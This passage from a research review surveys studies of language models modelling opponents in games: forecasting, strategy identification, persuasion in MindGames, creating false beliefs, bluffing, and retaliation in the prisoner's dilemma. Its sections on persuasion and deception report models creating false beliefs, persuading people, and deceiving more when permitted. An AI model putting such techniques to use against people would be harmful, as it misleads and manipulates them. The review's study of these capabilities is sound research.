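### Using information about an opponent and inferring it

The experiments with GPT-5.4 show more clearly where the difficulty lies. The model used medium reasoning effort to make forecasts for recorded ten-round matches.

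| What GPT-5.4 had besides the history | Matches | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0.064 |
| Nothing, but it also had to report what the opponent expected | 24 | 0.059 |
| Its own estimate of what the opponent expected | 6 | 0.043 |
| The opponent's true expectation | 6 | 0.015 |

Asking for a belief report made little difference to the error. The confidence interval for the change ran from −0.015 to +0.008, so the request could have helped or hurt slightly. Supplying the true expectation cut the error by about two thirds, and GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%).

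GPT-5.4 also responded to the content of the information it was given. It made worse choices when the researchers gave it expectations taken from other matches than when it used its own estimates.

Once the agent knows what its opponent expects, though, choosing a move in this game is easy, because in both roles the agent should pick the other option. If a hider expects the agent to look in option 1, it will probably hide in option 2, so the agent should look there. If a seeker expects the agent to hide in option 1, it will look there, so the agent should hide in option 2. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can make a simple one-step inference from a belief to an action, but it is weak evidence about harder games.

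GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring the expectation mainly because it lacked a good way to work out the rule behind an opponent's moves from a short record of them. It could do the calculation when given the exact rules by which an opponent updates its beliefs, and 52 of its 54 forecasts were then within 0.001 of the true probability. The histories also contained enough information to do better. A statistical predictor given the same 24 matches had an error of 0.019, less than a third of GPT-5.4's, although it had trained on many similar matches beforehand.

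These samples are small. The 54 decisions come from six matches, one for each combination of role and ToM opponent, and decisions within a match are not independent. Each match had ten rounds, so the model had at most nine past rounds to work from. The opponents' expectations typically stayed within about 11 percentage points of 50%, which makes a constant guess hard to beat. A model could estimate roughly which way the opponent was leaning and still be less accurate than a constant guess.

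Other researchers have found the reverse problem, in which models know something about another agent but fail to use it. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, calls predicting another agent's behavior literal theory of mind and adapting to it functional theory of mind. *EnactToM* (2026) measured both in tasks where agents with different information have to coordinate. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45% on questions about beliefs, but none could complete the tasks reproducibly. To act on a belief in these tasks, a model has to decide whom to inform, when, and through which partner, whereas in hide-and-seek it has to pick the other option.

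*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it unprompted, or has the right internal representation but does not connect it to its choice of action. GPT-5.4's results in hide-and-seek fit the second reason poorly, because explicitly asking the model what its opponent expected should then have helped. But the results do not show that the model lacked the information altogether. Sobotka and colleagues found that open models held better estimates internally than they gave in their answers, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on GPT-5.4.

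### Frequencies and rules

An agent can misread an opponent's history by counting moves and missing the rule that connects them. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always copies the agent's last move. If the agent plays rock half the time, so does the opponent, and an agent that only counts will forecast a 50% chance of rock even though the next move is certain. An agent that recognises the rule can win every round by playing whatever beats its own previous move.

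Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, tested whether models can tell such players apart. Seven model configurations read records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and chose each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen of the strategies played each move with a fixed frequency, and three reacted to the other player's last move. All seven configurations were less accurate on average for the reactive players, though the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.

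Longer records did not improve the models' accuracy and often reduced it. A simple statistical method, which picks the strategy that makes the observed moves most probable, was right every time, even with 100 rounds. The task is easy for this method because a random player would follow the copying rule 99 times in a row with a probability of only (1/3)⁹⁹. In 41.8% of 282 wrong identifications by the models, the chosen strategy had almost the same move frequencies as the true one, which made the mistake hard to notice from frequencies alone.

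Naming the right strategy did not guarantee a correct prediction. In another test, four configurations predicted one move at a time from the true history.

| Model | Correct predictions | Correct when it had identified the player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 52.5% | 66.7% |

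The models were given the list of strategies, which makes the task easier than recognising an unfamiliar opponent. Zhang and Sarkar's models had no such list when they looked up 30 past actions, but the scoring in that study made errors hard to interpret. Some methods keep an explicit opponent model outside the language model, and *SAGE* (2026) reports that its version usually settles on one type of opponent within fifteen games.

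### Evidence that stronger models do adapt

Several results are more favourable to language models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns of opponents that followed fixed rules sooner than people did, and won more often overall.

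Win rates were mostly lower against adaptive opponents, which look for patterns in the player's moves. To explain this, the researchers searched automatically for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The best programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 track how the opponent's next move depends on earlier moves, while the one for people only counts how often each move occurs. None of them accounts for an opponent that also models the player, so all are level-1 players. These programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and the models may compute their choices differently.

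*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterexample. GPT-5 at medium effort played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. It earned more than human participants against every level of opponent. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse. GPT-5 had an advantage because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

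The payoffs are good evidence that GPT-5 adapted to opponents that were modelling it. The evidence about its beliefs is weaker. Sohail and colleagues inferred those beliefs by fitting a mathematical model to its choices, and excluded the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model did not clearly point to one of the opponent's possible levels. In the remaining rounds, players who seemed to identify the opponent's level correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

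GPT-5's success is also a reason to be cautious about the hide-and-seek results. GPT-5.4 had its reasoning turned off in the live matches, and it had at most nine past rounds to use in the forecasting tests. It might have done better with reasoning and a longer history.

In a second game in the same study, payoffs again did not track forecast accuracy. The model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, against a program that decided whether to inspect. Asking for a prediction before each choice raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. DeepSeek's payoff also rose, from 18.0 to 25.1, with predictions no better than chance. DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds when not asked for predictions, which an adaptive inspector can easily exploit. It worked in about 40% of rounds when asked, and probably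 gained by becoming harder to predict.

### Quick adjustment after a change of strategy

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that switched from one standard strategy to another partway through the game. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example. After the switch, the best-performing model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants.

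This is weak evidence that models adapt faster than people. The paper does not name the models, and it says in its introduction that models adapt more slowly, which contradicts its results table. The table also gives a recovery time of 2.1 rounds against opponents that never changed strategy, so it is unclear exactly what recovery time measures. Still, it is plausible that models adjust within a few rounds, and this does not conflict with the poor forecasts in hide-and-seek.

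An agent can recover quickly from a change in the opponent's play without forecasting anything. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, responds to a switch from cooperation to defection one round later. An agent could also forecast that the opponent will do whatever it did most often in its last five moves. If the opponent had been cooperating, the forecast would change after three defections in a row. With a memory of 50 moves, the change would take 26 defections.

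But a short memory gives poor forecasts when the opponent is steady and partly random. If an opponent picks option 1 with probability p, an estimate of p from its last m moves has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 0.7, that is about 20 percentage points with five moves and 6 with fifty. An agent that relies on recent moves will therefore forecast badly until the opponent changes, though it will adjust quickly when that happens. Language models may rely on recent moves to some extent, since Sobotka and colleagues found that the internal estimates of open models gave extra weight to the most recent observations. Those estimates also gave extra weight to the earliest observations, which would slow adjustment.

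Singh and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed foresight, because they imposed the switch from outside and even a perfect model of the opponent could not have predicted it from earlier moves. Often, though, an opponent changes because of something the agent did, and then even a quick reaction comes too late. In the earlier example with a grim-trigger rival and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that defects earns only 14, even if it adjusts perfectly from the next round. It would have earned 30 by foreseeing the change and never defecting.

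## Choosing moves for their effect on another agent's beliefs

An agent that defects against a grim-trigger rival changes the rival's behaviour as a side effect. An agent can also change a rival's behaviour on purpose, by choosing an action for its effect on what the rival will believe and therefore do. Researchers call this ability planning theory of mind. A seller uses it when mentioning a second buyer, and a government uses it when announcing one move while preparing another.

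### Why this is harder than prediction

The idea comes from Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022). *Planning with Theory of Mind* explains it with an office worker named Harold, who wants lunch from a food truck that he saw in the north car park. The truck has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north without considering his beliefs, if she knows that he always goes where he last saw the truck.

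To send Harold south, Grace has to know what causes his choice. Suppose he uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south car park. His use of that door is a reliable sign that he is heading south, but urging him to use it would fail, because he would walk out and turn north. If Grace got him to look out of a south window instead, he would see the truck and go south.

Planning also takes more searching than prediction. A forecaster can stop at the most likely outcome, but a planner usually wants something that would not happen otherwise, and has to compare many actions to find one that causes it. If Grace wants to keep the truck's location from a colleague, she might announce free T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that only Harold wants one, but she would not get that idea from a record of Harold's past lunches.

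A bluff is harder still, because the other side has reason to doubt what it sees. In a Chinese legend, the general Zhuge Liang has only a few soldiers in a city when a large army arrives. He opens the gates and sits above them playing music. The enemy commander knows he is cautious, so he suspects an ambush and retreats. A commander who thought the open gates meant the city was undefended, or who recognized the trick, would have marched in. The bluff works only if the commander asks why a cautious general would leave his gates open and concludes that he has hidden troops.

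*100 Horsemen and the empty city* (Cotton and Liu, 2011) analysed the legend as a signalling game, in which one player's action may reveal something the other cannot see. As an invented example, suppose the attacker gains 1 by attacking a weak general, loses 3 by walking into an ambush and gets 0 by retreating. If w is the probability that the general is weak, attacking is worth w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3, which is positive only when w exceeds 0.75.

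Suppose also that strong generals always open their gates. If weak generals always do the same, the open gates carry no information. An attacker who started with w = 0.6 retreats, and the bluff works every time. An attacker who started with w = 0.9 attacks, so weak generals can't bluff every time. If they bluff with probability β, the attacker who sees open gates believes the general is weak with probability

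0.9β / (0.9β + 0.1),

which equals 0.75 when β is one third. In equilibrium, a weak general therefore flees two times in three. Cotton and Liu's model has the same pattern, with constant bluffing when the general is likely enough to be strong and a mixture of bluffing and fleeing when he is probably weak.

Sending honest signals requires similar reasoning. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a planner needs a model of how an observer infers goals from actions to make its own goal obvious.

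### What the persuader must find out in MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust and the speed of AI development, so there are nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine facts and tries to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of them. To win, the persuader must reveal two of those four and withhold the other two, and it cannot lie.

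Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes public trust and dislikes fast development. The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each effect it dislikes.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development, C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
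| Also that B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In a tie, the target keeps its earlier preference. Praising A is therefore not enough, and telling the target everything makes it choose B.

The target was a program that believed whatever the persuader disclosed. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteered nothing. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see these and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader had to ask about them.

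Guessing rarely works. A persuader that picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then mentioning both helpful ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. Moore and colleagues used 10% as their threshold for chance.

In the revealed condition, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of its games, and 124 human participants won 22% of theirs. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance. Its exact score there is unclear because different comparisons in the paper imply 10% and 18%. DeepSeek R1 showed the same pattern, winning about 70% of its games in the revealed condition. People scored low on average, but some won every game and others won none.

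The transcripts help explain the gap. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and the models did so in at most 23%. None of the people had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

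o1-preview could play the hidden version well when the format pushed it to ask questions. Its success rate rose to 60% when the prompt included an example of a well-played game, and to 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they count against the paper's conclusion that planning theory of mind is "absent in LLMs". The model could evidently use the answers, but it seldom thought to ask. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models had a different problem, since the same changes made them ask more questions without winning more games.

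### How models persuade people without this ability

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, February 2026), by the same group, reports tests of o3, a stronger OpenAI model from April 2025. The group first repeated the game against the program, then replaced the program with people who either played a role with assigned preferences or acted on their own views. The table shows how often the persuader won.

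| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program in the hidden condition. Unlike o1-preview, it asked a fair number of questions, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as people did, and disclosing extra facts can lose the game.

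Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition, and the samples are small. The 94% figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers also discarded over 40% of the role-play games and over half of the games about real views, because the target's first choice did not match the preferences they had been given or had stated in a survey.

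o3 did not win over these people by learning more about them. In the hidden role-play games, it asked an average of 0.4 questions and disclosed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. It would have sided with o3 in 2% of games, whereas the human targets did so in 51%. Human persuaders relied on the same leniency, with 2% and 34%.

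Part of the difference comes from how people converse. They volunteer what they want and what they would like to know, so the persuader has less need to ask. They can also break a tie in the persuader's favour, which the program never did, and they respond to rhetoric. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which was an attempt to change the target's values rather than its knowledge.

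Across the role-play games, the human targets chose an option that was better for them than the program's choice 19% of the time, and the program never did better than they did, so mistakes alone do not explain their choices. Some proposals suited both sides, so the persuaders succeeded partly because they and their targets had common interests, which might not be true of real adversaries.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive tactics, such as giving many arguments, and lacks a causal model of the target's mind. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning or the program's unnatural replies could also explain the results. The 65% result in the revealed condition shows that o3 could often work out which facts would change the target's choice once it knew what the target believed and wanted. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern in hide-and-seek,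 where it used the opponent's expectations well when researchers supplied them but inferred them poorly.

### Creating beliefs through actions

An agent can change what others believe without saying anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) gave models a set of rooms, objects and characters, and a list of beliefs to produce. One goal was for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals combined up to three such beliefs, or concerned what one character believes about another's beliefs.

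Six models and a group of people attempted 600 tasks. For comparison, the models also read stories in which the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. The pass rates below follow from the paper's statistics.

| | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
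| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

The false-belief tasks are the better test because the model has to control what the character does not see. To create a true belief, it only has to let the character see what happens, and even Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, usually managed that. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually say what the characters in a finished story believed, but were much worse at creating those beliefs. This fits Ho and colleagues' argument that planning requires more than prediction.

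GPT-5 is the exception, doing about as well at acting as at answering questions. In 74 tasks it created the false beliefs despite failing the matching questions. A question-and-answer test would have underestimated its ability. Its performance varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a military base, so it may depend partly on wording.

GPT-5's result is compatible with o3's failure in MindGames because the tasks differ in what the agent has to discover. The characters in Slater and colleagues' task believe only what they have seen, so the agent can work out their beliefs by tracking where they have been. In the hidden version of MindGames, the agent starts without knowing what the target believes or wants.

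### What changes when the target resists

The targets in these experiments had little reason to resist. The MindGames program made no inference from the persuader's silence about proposal B, which a suspicious target would treat as a warning. The human targets were told to listen to the other player. Slater and colleagues' characters went wherever the model sent them. Nobody in any of the games could punish a persuader for misleading them.

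People often become wary when someone tries to persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews research in which people who recognise a persuasive tactic reinterpret the message, and in which a warning beforehand can lead them to argue back. Experiments may not include such wary targets, even when the mathematical theory behind them does. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) start from a theory that can handle a receiver who fully anticipates the sender's motives. They found that stronger models such as DeepSeek R1 were more persuasive, but they tested this on a small receiver model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained models to be more persuasive, and the gains carried over to other receivers, but the receiver used in training was kept fixed and so could not learn to resist.

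A high success rate against such targets is therefore weak evidence that a model could mislead an adversary. In the empty-city example, a weak general can bluff every time if the attacker always fears an ambush, but has to flee two-thirds of the time if the attacker reasons about the general's incentives and knows that 90% of generals are weak.

Failure with the MindGames program is more informative than success. The program answered truthfully when anyone asked about its preferences, which a rival in a negotiation would rarely do. A model that doesn't ask, or that asks and then discloses the harmful facts anyway, is unlikely to do better against a rival that lies about what it wants. The program's stilted replies may have made o3 look worse than it is, since o3 did much better with people. But an adversary that hides its intentions is more like the program, which volunteered nothing, than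 like a talkative participant.

In poker, opponents do resist, but it is hard to tell whether a bluff was planned. *Poker Arena* (2026) notes that a deliberate bluff and a careless raise with a weak hand look the same in a record of moves. Its bluffing score therefore relies partly on another language model, which checks the player's written reasoning for signs of intent. *Readable Minds* (2026) separately counts bluffs that an agent makes because it predicts its opponent will fold. The success of these bluffs depends on how well the agent predicts its opponent, and the agents' descriptions of their opponents were directionally correct in 31 of 56 cases, which is not significantly better than chance.

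More deception does not necessarily bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language model agents competed for contracts by bidding. Explicit permission to deceive raised the deception density score of GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate.

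## Expecting and carrying out retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Nobody in the persuasion experiments could punish a model for misleading them, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects in one round may face defection in the next. Most studies of models playing this game show whether a model punishes a rival that defects, but not whether it refrains from defecting because it expects punishment.

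A player can punish defection, or cooperate, without predicting how its rival will respond. Tit-for-tat does both by copying the rival's last move. To test whether a player cooperates because it expects punishment for defecting, researchers need to remove or reduce the threat of punishment and see whether the player still cooperates. They can announce which round is the last or make another round unlikely.

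| Player | After the rival defects | In a known last round with a cooperative rival | When another round is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Myopic | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Cooperates only for fear of retaliation | Usually defects | Defects | Defects |

The last two players differ when many rounds remain, because the myopic player defects then too.

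### GPT-4's response to a single defection

Much of this research starts from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, but it tested models from 2022 and 2023 that are now very old: GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models knew that each match lasted ten rounds. Players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing.

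In one test, the partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the wording and the order of the options made little difference, but GPT-4 resumed cooperation when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive matches grim trigger, a strategy that requires remembering only whether the rival has ever defected. It was also profitable, because against a partner that cooperates regardless, a defector earns 10 points per round and a cooperator earns 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds. GPT-4 could therefore have refused to forgive with a good model of its partner, a bad one or none.

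GPT-4 did not change its play in the tenth and last round, or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. A player that cooperated only to avoid punishment would have defected in the last round. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked backward induction, the ability to reason from the last round back to earlier ones. The model also had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason in writing first.

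Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own did help in a different game, the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Against a partner that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, although it could predict the alternation correctly from round five. When asked to predict first, it began to alternate as well. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt improved coordination between GPT-4 and its human partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not significantly change the participants' scores.

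The alternating partner alternated regardless of what GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 could predict its moves by extrapolating the pattern. The prompt helped GPT-4 use a prediction it could already make, but the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could predict how a partner would respond to GPT-4's moves.

### Tournaments with an uncertain ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how likely punishment was. They ran seven tournaments, six of which put models from OpenAI and Google among ten classic programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase higher-scoring players gained copies and lower-scoring ones lost them. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short reason for each.

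The payoffs were the same as in the earlier worked example. The prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% (a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). A player who expects a grim-trigger rival to retaliate should cooperate in the first two cases and defect in the third. The table compares this prediction with how often the two newer models cooperated across all opponents.

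| Chance of ending | Value of cooperating with grim trigger | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated less when future punishment was less likely, as expected of a player that takes punishment into account. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where punishment was least likely, and it never defected first there, so fear of retaliation can't explain its behavior.

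One mistake suggests that Gemini used the length of the match in its reasoning. In the 75% tournament, it once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33, and it chose to cooperate, which would have been right for a match of four rounds. This is some evidence against the explanation that Gemini had simply learned that people defect in short games, without working out what a rival would do. It is one case, but it was the only time in the coded sample from that tournament that Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated.

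Gemini 2.5 Flash was less impressive against grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A player that foresees this retaliation can avoid it by always cooperating. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in only 70% of rounds against grim trigger, so it must have provoked the punishment in some of its 20 matches. It averaged 21.9 points per match, compared with 37.7 against the more forgiving win-stay, lose-shift program. Part of that difference is luck in how long the matches lasted. No strategy can average much more than three points per round against win-stay, lose-shift, so those matches must have averaged over twelve rounds, when about ten was typical.

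Survival in the tournaments is also poor evidence of foresight. The 75% tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, a program that defects first and then repeats its rival's last move. That rule survived even though its moves don't depend on how long a match is likely to last. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, the most successful entrant was a program that assigned probabilities to four possible types of rival and chose the best response to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven, while Gemini stayed at two and GPT-4o mini rose to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected these counts.

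### Forgiveness by model family

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each model cooperated right after a rival exploited its cooperation. In the seventh tournament, they added Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, and kept only two programs.

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | did not play |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | did not play |
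| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | did not play |
| 10%, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Gemini was always the least forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints", but how often a model forgave depended heavily on its opponents. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among other language models as among classic programs, even when the chance of the match ending was the same.

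Singh and colleagues entered models in a larger tournament against 240 classic strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. The traits they measured, such as how often a player defects right after its rival does, concern how players punish, so they don't establish whether the models expected punishment.

### Two definitions of modelling an opponent

The written reasons could show whether a model expected retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, code a random tenth of the reasons. The coders noted whether each reason mentioned how long the match might last and whether it modelled the opponent.

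Google's and Anthropic's models disagreed about opponent modelling in 424 cases. Google's model found it in 73.0% of the reasons and Anthropic's in 85.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for opponent modelling and 0.75 for the time horizon. Google's model counted only reasons that stated an explicit hypothesis about the opponent, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while Anthropic's counted any reason that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will too".

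Under the looser definition, a tit-for-tat player that wrote down its rule would count as modelling its opponent. The stricter definition excludes this case, but it still accepts a label for the opponent without a prediction of how the opponent would respond to a defection. Neither coder was looking for conditional predictions of this kind.

The definitions also affect a result about punishment. The coded sample pools each company's older and newer models, so OpenAI's figures cover both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's models retaliated against 76.2% of defections when their reason was coded as modelling the opponent, and against none when it wasn't. For Google's models, the rates were 96.6% and 84.9% respectively. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that modelling the opponent allows OpenAI's models to punish. But a reason for retaliating will almost always mention what the opponent did,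 which is often enough to count as modelling. The zero is also based on only about 23 cases.

A few reasons do contain a forecast of retaliation. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the rival had cooperated six times in a row. Gemini considered that it might be an unconditional cooperator or a player like tit-for-tat, which would probably defect in the next round if Gemini defected now. It compared the single gain with the later losses and cooperated. This conditional forecast was partly correct. The rival was playing win-stay, lose-shift, which would have defected in the next round but returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. Constant defection against that strategy earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for an expected total of 13.1, slightly more than the 12 from cooperation. Gemini could not have identified the strategy from six rounds of cooperation.

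*The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes similar reasoning from another model, Llama 4 Scout, in a game where undercutting the other player gives a higher payoff in the short run. The quoted reasoning is that undercutting could bring a "much lower payoff for both players in subsequent rounds".

### Changes across providers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. In cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

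The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell over time, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline was not general across OpenAI's models. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%. That gap is harder to interpret, because the Haiku models played against both language models and fixed programs, while the larger models played only against fixed programs.

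Cooperation rates also depend on the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated far more in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, except for Gemini in the 75% condition. The prompt in Affonso's games stated the number of rounds, usually ten, so we can see what happened when players could no longer be punished.

| Model | Cooperated after rival cooperated | Cooperated after rival defected | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 10 |
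|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then always defected in round ten. A player that had cooperated only to avoid punishment would do the same. The model's written reasoning often referred to trust and reputation through round nine, then to defecting in round ten. This result is the best evidence in this comparison that a model's cooperation depends on the possibility of retaliation.

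Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most last rounds, which Affonso takes as a sign that it may value cooperation for its own sake. People cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games. Some of Opus's rivals were programs that defect, so the fall in its cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% may not be even a partial response to the approaching end. A model that rarely cooperates after a defection would cooperate well below 100% of the time against such a group even if it ignored the end of the game.

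GPT-5 Nano plays like a myopic agent, since it defects whether or not later rounds follow. The rates alone are not enough to tell whether it failed to foresee the other player's response, or foresaw it and reasoned back from the known last round. That reasoning also leads to defection from the start.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate after a defection. But tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ only after the rival resumes cooperating, when tit-for-tat also cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting. A single rate of cooperation after defections therefore can't show which strategy a model resembles. Akata and colleagues' experiment can, because the partner defected once and then cooperated.

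### Endings that the players could not see

If a model doesn't know when the game will end, its cooperation in the last round reveals little. In a paper released in March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported that their prisoner's dilemma had a random length with a limit known to the players. They later audited the paper and found that every match had lasted exactly 15 rounds, and that the prompt had shown the current round number but nothing about the end.

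Among valid answers, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five. The players didn't know that round 15 was the last, so the late cooperation is not a clear departure from backward induction. A player that feared retaliation would have had good reason to keep cooperating, but two tit-for-tat players would also have kept cooperating, as would models with a general preference for cooperation. The players also exchanged messages before each move, so promises may have contributed to the cooperation. For these reasons, Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer compare the result with an equilibrium, and they say that causal claims about opponent modelling would require partners that follow a script.

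The empty answers that their software logged as defections also made Kimi K2 Thinking falsely appear to plan ahead, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes another repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the software records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry. Any experiment with this rule can make a model look more punitive than it is.

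### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

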